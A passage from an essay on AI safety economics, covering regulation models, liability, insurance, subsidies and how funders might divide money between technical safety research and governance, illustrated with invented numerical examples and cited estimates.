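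For example, suppose that five businesses each want a safety level of 40 and pay 1 for each unit of safety they add. The provider pays 0.1 for each unit of data, and its contribution to safety is the square root of the number of units it collects. It charges a subscription that captures half of what the model is worth to each business. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects 156 units of data, which contribute 12.5 units of safety, and each business adds the remaining 27.5.

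Doubling the provider's contribution would cost it an extra 47 and save the businesses 62.5 in total. But the provider would recover only half of that saving, about 31, through higher fees, so it doesn't do the extra work. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately.

The companies may do more safety work than is best for the industry as a whole, because a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals. If the five companies sell fairly similar products, their safety target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise the industry's profit. It is also about 9 percent above the level that would be best for companies and customers together, not counting customers' direct harm from accidents. If the products are less alike, the target can fall below that second level.

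The table applies several policies to the same invented example.

| Policy | Provider's contribution | Added by each business | Final safety | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 27.5 | 40 | |
| Minimum of 60 for the finished product | 12.5 | 47.5 | 60 | Lower |
| Audit that makes the provider contribute 25 | 25 | 15 | 40 | Higher |
| Fines that double preventable accident costs | 12.5 | 44.1 | 56.6 | Lower |
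| Subsidy for half of the businesses' safety costs | 6.3 | 50.3 | 56.6 | Higher |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's safety costs | 25 | 15 | 40 | Higher |

Auditing the provider shifts safety work to the provider, which can do it more cheaply, but the businesses cut their own safety work by the same amount. The finished product becomes safer only if the audit requires more safety than the total the businesses were aiming for. Fines and minimum standards for the finished product raise safety, but they also cut profits, so businesses may adopt AI more slowly or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid that problem, but taxpayers pay for them. Subsidising the businesses also leads the provider to do less safety work, because that work now saves the businesses less money.

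Moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider raises the provider's fees to cover it and changes nothing else. New liability for the provider increases safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost makes the whole enterprise less profitable, and safety work can fall.

Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds that a weak standard never lowers safety. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues model costs differently and leave out competition between businesses that use the AI model. A legislator therefore can't assume either result without knowing how a particular market works.

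Tsoy's model covers only small, frequent errors and assumes perfect enforcement. In the model, someone in the supply chain pays for accidents, so the market provides a fair amount of safety even without rules. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the supply chain.

### No equivalent of a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, so a government can charge every emitter the same price per tonne. The AI equivalent would be a charge on the hazard each system adds, which nobody can measure. Computing power is easier to measure, but the danger it creates depends on how developers use it. Jensen and colleagues found that taxing computing power can make AI less safe when safety is cheap.

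*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows how much a government would need to know to set the right tax. In its model, any sector can adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming.

Gradual adoption is best because it gives people time to learn whether the technology is disastrous. In one illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that it is, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a more powerful technology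 does more damage, and little is lost by waiting compared with the larger future gains.

Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. The tax that would correct this in a given sector is

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

- μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous.
- λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive.
- η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back.
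- δ is the damage to society, and γ is the part the company would bear, both as multiples of Q.
- Q is the quality of the technology.
- ρ is the discount rate, and g is how fast the technology improves.

In a sector where the damage would be four times the technology's output and the company would bear half of it, the tax depends heavily on how fast the technology improves. With the values in the illustration and a discount rate of 4 percent, the tax is 71 percent of output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 percent if it improves by 3.8 percent. To set the tax, a regulator would have to know the growth rate very precisely, as well as the damage in each sector.

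A single tax for all sectors is easier to set, but it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. Companies adopt first where their own losses would be smallest, which may be where the harm to the public would be greatest. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox as an alternative. Sectors with low potential for harm could use the technology freely, and the others would have to wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. A regulator would still have to judge which sectors are most dangerous, but wouldn't need to put a price on the danger. The EU's AI Act does something similar by applying stricter duties to uses it classes as high-risk.

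The sandbox controls how people use a technology, not how companies develop it, so it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased AI model. The theoretical model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, some early adoption could be worth the risk.

### Penalties that come too late

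Another way to avoid estimating the risk in advance is to make companies pay after the harm has happened. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than restrictions imposed beforehand in many of the scenarios in his model. (He is not the Gan of the racing model.)

Liability deters a company only from causing harm it could pay for. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, might have gone bankrupt. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $2 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. A bigger disaster could still cost more than any company owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

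Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that a government could credibly threaten to tax companies after a disaster. By then, any company able to stop using the technology would have stopped, so the tax wouldn't change what anyone did.

Insurance turns a possible future penalty into a cost the company pays now. If a developer had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, an insurer would have to charge at least $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so the premium alone probably wouldn't slow the company much. The insurer's conditions might matter more, since it could refuse to cover a developer that skipped important precautions.

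Trout accepts that private companies can't insure against existential catastrophe, but expects precautions against smaller disasters to also reduce the risk of an existential one. The government could also charge developers a premium for the uninsurable risk and spend the money on safety. This would in effect be a tax on risk, so the government would again have to estimate the risk, which experts disagree widely about. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

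### Subsidies that also pay for capability

Safety research can make an AI model more capable or easier to sell, whereas research on solar panels doesn't make coal plants more productive. For example, language models sometimes invent facts, which makes banks and other cautious customers reluctant to rely on them. Trout points out that a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Companies therefore have a strong reason to work on it without a subsidy, but much less reason to try to prevent rare catastrophes.

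Suppose a company spends $80 million on making its products reliable and $20 million on preventing catastrophes. If the government paid half of all its safety costs, $40 million of the $50 million subsidy would go to work that already had a commercial reward. The company could spend the money it saved on developing more capable models. Subsidizing only the catastrophe work at the same rate would cost $10 million, or the government could use the full $50 million to fund much more of that work.

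But the government would then have to decide what counts as catastrophe work, and companies would have a reason to relabel other research as such. The AI Futures Project has proposed making companies publish their safety research. This would reduce the temptation to relabel, but it would also make safety methods easier to copy, so companies would have less reason to pay for the research themselves. A government that required publication might therefore need to offer a larger subsidy.

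### Adding safety to an existing system

In the 2012 climate model, a temporary subsidy can be enough because clean energy replaces dirty energy. Developers usually add safety methods to a dangerous AI system instead of replacing it, and go on making the system more capable.

AI safety is closer to the version of the climate model in which scientists make the same machines pollute less and the subsidy has to be permanent. It might still need only temporary help if it is one of Cotton-Barratt's once-and-done problems, but containment, at least, doesn't look like one.

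Trout cites researchers' proposals to replace today's systems with AI that is safe by design or comes with mathematically verified guarantees. Such systems would have to compete with language models, which improve reliably with more data and computing power and so attract most of the money and talent. This advantage resembles the lead that dirty technology has in the climate model. If a safer design could eventually compete on performance, a temporary subsidy might get it to that point. Nobody has shown that a safer design can compete, or estimated how easily customers would switch to one.

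### A third failure and a different kind of rule

The prize for getting ahead of rivals is a third source of market failure in AI. It would still give developers a reason to hurry even if they had to pay for all the damage they caused and research were subsidized. AI may therefore need a common limit on speed as well as the two climate policies.

The general case for using two policies still holds, because subsidising research doesn't make companies use a costly safety method, and requiring safety doesn't pay them for knowledge that rivals will copy. This reasoning isn't specific to energy. It applies to AI wherever safety methods are costly to use and easy to copy, which is more plausible for preventing catastrophes than for making chatbots reliable.

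The climate figures don't carry over to AI. The 36 percent tax and the 35-year subsidy in the earlier example depend on how easily clean energy replaces dirty energy, and nobody has a comparable number for AI. A carbon price is also hard to copy, because a government can't yet measure what it would be charging for. It would have to rely mostly on safety standards, limits on speed and bans on the most dangerous uses. A carbon price lets each company find its own cheapest way to cut emissions, but a regulator that requires particular AI precautions has to know which ones work, so it depends more on technical research.

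## How the interactions bear on dividing money between the two

A funder of AI safety work has to decide how to divide money between technical research and governance. The usual economic rule is to divide it so that the last dollar does equal good in each. If the last dollar spent on governance adds more to the probability of survival than the last dollar spent on research, the funder should move money from research to governance. As the money moves, an extra dollar does less good in governance and more in research, and the funder should stop when the two are equal.

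How much good a dollar does in technical safety research depends on how good governance already is, and vice versa. So a funder can't compare a research grant with a governance grant by looking only at the quality of each.

### When research gets cheaper

Suppose safety, S, follows the constant-elasticity function described earlier, with weight a on research. One more unit of research adds a × T^(r−1) × S^(1−r), and one more unit of governance adds (1 − a) × G^(r−1) × S^(1−r). Divide each gain by its price and set the two equal, and the terms in S cancel. Since the elasticity is 1/(1 − r), this leaves

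T/G = [(a/(1 − a)) × (price of G / price of T)]^elasticity

Because S cancels, the best ratio for a given budget is the same whether the probability of survival equals S, its square root or any other increasing function of S. This holds even when changing the function turns research and governance from complements into substitutes.

When research becomes cheaper, the funder should buy more of it, but each unit also costs less, so research's share of the budget can rise or fall depending on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The table assumes equal weights and a budget that starts out evenly split.

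| Elasticity | Research share if its price halves | Research share if its price falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 91% |

When the elasticity of substitution between research and governance is below 1, research is a poor replacement for governance. If research gets cheaper, governance becomes the bottleneck, so the funder should spend less on research, which still buys somewhat more of it, and move the savings to governance. When the elasticity is above 1, research is a good replacement, and a lower price is a reason to spend more on it.

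The price of technical safety research could conceivably fall by 90 percent, at least for work on measurable failures, where Anthropic's research agents cost far less per hour than people. Two funders could reasonably respond to the same fall in opposite ways, one by moving money toward technical research and the other by moving it toward governance.

Taxes affect prices too. American donors can deduct gifts to research charities but not gifts to groups that mainly lobby. If the deduction is worth 35 cents per dollar, a dollar given to lobbying costs the donor as much as $1.54 given to research. With equal weights, the donor should put 55 percent of the after-tax budget into lobbying if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 39 percent if it is 2.

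### A budget of 100 under three models

Suppose one funder pays for everything and has 100 to spend. Spending x on research brings it to a level of x/(x + 20), and spending y on governance brings it to y/(y + 80). Research therefore reaches half its maximum level with 20 of spending, while governance needs 80. These formulas are invented. The table shows the probability of survival under four spending plans.

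| Research / governance | Weakest link | Survival needs both (multiplied) | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 38 / 62 | 44% | 29% | 81% |
| 50 / 50 | 38% | 27% | 82% |
| 80 / 20 | 20% | 16% | 84% |

If safety equals the weaker input, the best plan is to spend 20 units on research and 80 on governance, which brings both inputs to 0.5. If the two inputs multiply, the best plan is 38 on research and 62 on governance. If either input is enough, it is 80 on research and 20 on governance, because research is the cheaper way to get one reliable protection. With that 80/20 split, the last unit spent on either input adds 0.16 percentage points to safety.

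A funder who assumes either input alone is enough, when safety equals the weaker of the two, ends up with 20 percent safety instead of 50. The opposite mistake lowers safety by only 9 points, because two moderately good protections are still useful when one would have been enough.

The best plans differ only because governance costs more than research here. If both had the same curve, an even split would be best in all three models. The curves' shape also matters, because if every extra dollar removed the same percentage of an input's remaining chance of failure, and either input were enough, it would be best to spend everything on the cheaper one.

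### Money that others already spend

Most funders control only a small part of total funding, so they have to start from what others spend. Suppose others already spend 80 units on research and 20 on governance, and a small funder adds one more.

| | Gain if the unit goes to research | Gain if it goes to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0 | 0.79 points |
| Survival needs both (multiplied) | 0.04 points | 0.63 points |
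| Either is enough | 0.16 points | 0.16 points |

In the weakest-link world, the small funder should give everything to governance. Others would have to add 300 to governance before research became the bottleneck. In the multiplied world, governance is still about 16 times better. If either research or governance is enough on its own, the choice doesn't matter.

The best way to divide money depends on what others have already spent. If they spent 20 on research and 80 on governance, another unit of research would do about four times as much good as another unit of governance, both when the two multiply and when either is enough. In the weakest-link case, a unit given to only one of them would then do nothing, so a small funder would have to divide its gift.

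In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy work for the research group Rethink Priorities, suggests a simpler rule of thumb, that cost-effectiveness may scale with the inverse of the amount already invested. This follows from the constant-elasticity function if the weights are equal, the elasticity is 1, and each input grows in proportion to spending. Under this rule, if research gets 10 times as much money as governance, the next dollar for governance is worth 10 times as much as the next dollar for research. At an elasticity of 0.5 it is worth 100 times as much, and at an elasticity of 2 only about 3 times.

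The right split depends on the weights of research and governance as much as on the elasticity of substitution between them. At an elasticity of 1, if research has ten times the weight of governance, the right ratio of spending is ten to one, and the smaller budget for governance is not a reason to increase it. Nobody has measured the weights or the elasticity.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation, which is the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mainly training people and supporting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Many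 of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice.

No source divides these totals cleanly between research and governance. Dickens quickly estimated that work on getting safety proposals adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing officials, receives less than 10 percent as much funding as all research, including policy research. The blog The Counterfactual reports that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 in 2025. It puts the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million, though large technology companies also lobby on many other issues.

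Advocacy therefore looks scarcer than research in funding, though not necessarily in results. A law that costs little to draft can change the behaviour of every developer, while billions of dollars of research may leave the central problem unsolved.

### Money that displaces other money

Developers may cut their own safety budgets when outsiders pay for the same work. Suppose a research dollar would do twice as much good as a governance dollar if nobody reacted. If developers cut their own spending by 60 cents for each outside dollar, the research dollar does only 0.8 times as much good as the governance dollar. But companies can answer advocacy with more lobbying. If lobbying cancelled half of advocacy's effect, the research dollar would again do more good.

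Outside funders can avoid some of the displacement by choosing research that companies have little reason to do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines what companies are likely to work on. It also lists questions that a funder should ask separately:

- How promising is the approach?
- Would it bring other benefits?
- Could it do harm?
- Is the institution well placed to do it or pay for it?

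Academia, for example, may suit research into how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

If displacement is strong, the choice of projects within research and governance matters more than the choice between the two. A dollar spent on a treaty verification method that no company would build could do more good than a dollar spent on either containment or general advocacy.

### What to fund first

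Safety research builds knowledge that keeps its value, so early spending protects people for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the computing power for extra safety research comes from the customers' share, the company should do more of that research early, because the knowledge reduces every later hazard and customers lose less while models are still weak.

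In Gan's baseline, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during takeoff. Putting these resources into safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if AI is initially less dangerous. These results concern a company's computing power, so they are only suggestive for donors. In growth models by the economist Charles Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety spending instead rises as society gets richer. Gan's result depends on the danger ending with takeoff and on safety learning growing with the share of computing power devoted to it rather than the amount.

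New rules can pass suddenly after years of inaction. Funders can't buy that opportunity when it comes, but they can pay for people who are ready to use it. In his Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the answers it produces, such as expertise, credibility and a larger field. He gives the example of nuclear weapons, which H.G. Wells imagined in 1913. The attempts at international control in 1945 and 1946 still depended on individuals, espionage and bargaining that nobody could have planned for. Dafoe concludes that it is better to train adaptable experts than to write a detailed plan years in advance.

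Dickens draws a different conclusion about timing. Research works best when there are many years left, and he doubts that there are. He argues that it may be too late by the time researchers agree on how to govern AI, so funders should move from policy research towards drafting laws and persuading people to pass them.

Short deadlines count against funding research, but governance can lengthen them. Suppose a research programme takes five years and has a 40 percent chance of finishing before dangerous systems arrive. If a law delays those systems by two years and raises the chance to 70 percent, the programme is worth 1.75 times as much. But the programme has to start now, because a funder who spends on advocacy first and waits for the law before starting research uses up the time the law adds.

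The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* supports funding governance before technical research. If research gives reckless companies the lead whenever policy is weak, funders should delay research until rules exist, or at least the research that burdens cautious companies. The post itself recommends more money for lobbying, and moving money from research only if necessary. That milder advice is easier to justify if some research lowers the safety tax instead of raising it.

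### Not knowing which model holds

Nobody knows which model describes AI, and this favours a mixed portfolio for the field as a whole. In the example with a budget of 100, if the three models are equally likely, the best plan is to spend about 32 on research and 68 on governance. Whichever model is right, this plan falls no more than 5 points short of the best plan for that model.

An extreme plan makes sense only if someone is very confident in a single model. If someone is 80 percent sure that either input is enough, and thinks the other two models are equally likely, research should get about 55, not 80.

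If a funder gives equal odds to the multiplied model and the model where either is enough, and rules out the weakest-link model, the interactions cancel. This is because the average of T × G and T + G − T × G is (T + G)/2. The funder can then judge research and governance separately, and the best split is about 47 and 53.

When others spend 80 units on research and 20 on governance, and the three models are equally likely, the expected gain from one more unit is about 0.07 points for research and 0.53 for governance. One unit changes these returns very little, so a small donor should give all of it to governance, despite being uncertain which model is right. The field becomes balanced if donors know what others have funded and respond to it.

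Gan found that, in most of the cases tested, a regulator loses little by not knowing how safety research works. A company could commit in advance to a constant division of computing power and do almost as well as if it had known. The exception was safety work that also advances capability, because such work changes the cost of a rule.

### The case for more advocacy and verification

Dickens recommends talking to policymakers and writing legislation, mainly because both get little money. He answers several objections:

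- Rules may be politically impossible, but SB 1047 came close to becoming law.
- Advocacy may backfire, but he found that peaceful protests increase public support, and he expects milder advocacy to be no worse.
- A weak law may use up the will to pass a strong one, but in his brief review of past cases weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not.

He has no background in policy and concedes that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default. He also thinks some advocacy has already done harm by telling people how important AI will be, which encouraged them to build it.

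The Counterfactual argues from diminishing returns. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so research can't absorb billions of dollars quickly, whereas film, advertising and political campaigns already can. Its own example weakens the argument, because a documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director took about $713,000 at the American box office, roughly 64,000 tickets. An industry that can absorb money won't necessarily change minds with it. The blog replies that campaigners should aim at streaming services, citing the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households on Netflix.

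Research has also absorbed more money than this argument suggests. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, including money for fieldbuilding and security, and said it keeps finding projects worth backing. It is harder to say whether the last of those projects did as much good as the first.

Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund, also lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities it supported in 2025. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the programmer Jaan Tallinn, has announced a verification prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. The forum argument about warning signs leads to similar advice.

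### The case for more technical work

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, plans for worlds in which governments and companies do little. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which needs the most support, and 75 percent under Plan E, which involves almost no dedicated safety effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power for reducing the risk. He thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, so people working inside AI companies are very important.

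The gap between 7 and 75 percent could instead be a reason to spend on political will, which seems to make so much difference. In an invented example, the choice between a verification tool and a containment method depends on the chance of a treaty. The tool adds 10 points to the probability of survival if there is a treaty and nothing otherwise. The method adds 4 points without a treaty and 1 point with one. If the chance of a treaty is 20 percent, the tool adds 2 points on average and the method adds 3.4. At 40 percent, the tool adds 4 and the method 2.8. The two are equal at about 31 percent.

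Greenblatt's advice is therefore strongest for people who can't do much to change the chance of a treaty. A funder large enough to raise that chance should also count the resulting increase in the verification tool's value. Advocacy and verification complement each other in this example, while advocacy makes containment less valuable.

Coefficient Giving attributes its increase in spending mostly to urgency. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will scale up alignment research, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. It has also hired someone to lead its policy work in Washington, so it isn't relying on research alone.

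Coefficient Giving says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its growth. According to The Counterfactual, three investigators on its technical safety team handled $140 million in a year. When staff time is the limit, a funder should divide it so that the last hour, rather than the last dollar, does equal good in each use. A small governance grant that looks excellent per dollar may then be a worse use of an investigator's time than a large research grant that takes as long to assess. More grantmakers with policy experience would reduce that disadvantage.

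### The case for a broad portfolio

Dafoe favours funding a variety of work because he is unsure where the danger will come from. Someone who expects one superintelligent system to arrive soon should concentrate on the few developers likely to build it and on their safety work. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, and to upset military balances and weaken democracies, should spread money across more kinds of governance and social science. Dafoe takes both possibilities seriously but still thinks funders have to set priorities, which he says becomes harder with a wider range of options.

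*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* argues that alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security can each improve the odds, alone or together. When the essay appeared, standards and information security got little attention from people worried about existential risk, and many of them thought careful AI projects did net harm by adding another competitor to the race.

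Funding "any and all" work leaves open how much research and governance should each get. If their benefits multiply, funding a little of both is safer than leaving one out, but the split can still be badly unbalanced. Funders who choose their shares by copying one another will repeat any mistake in the original choice.
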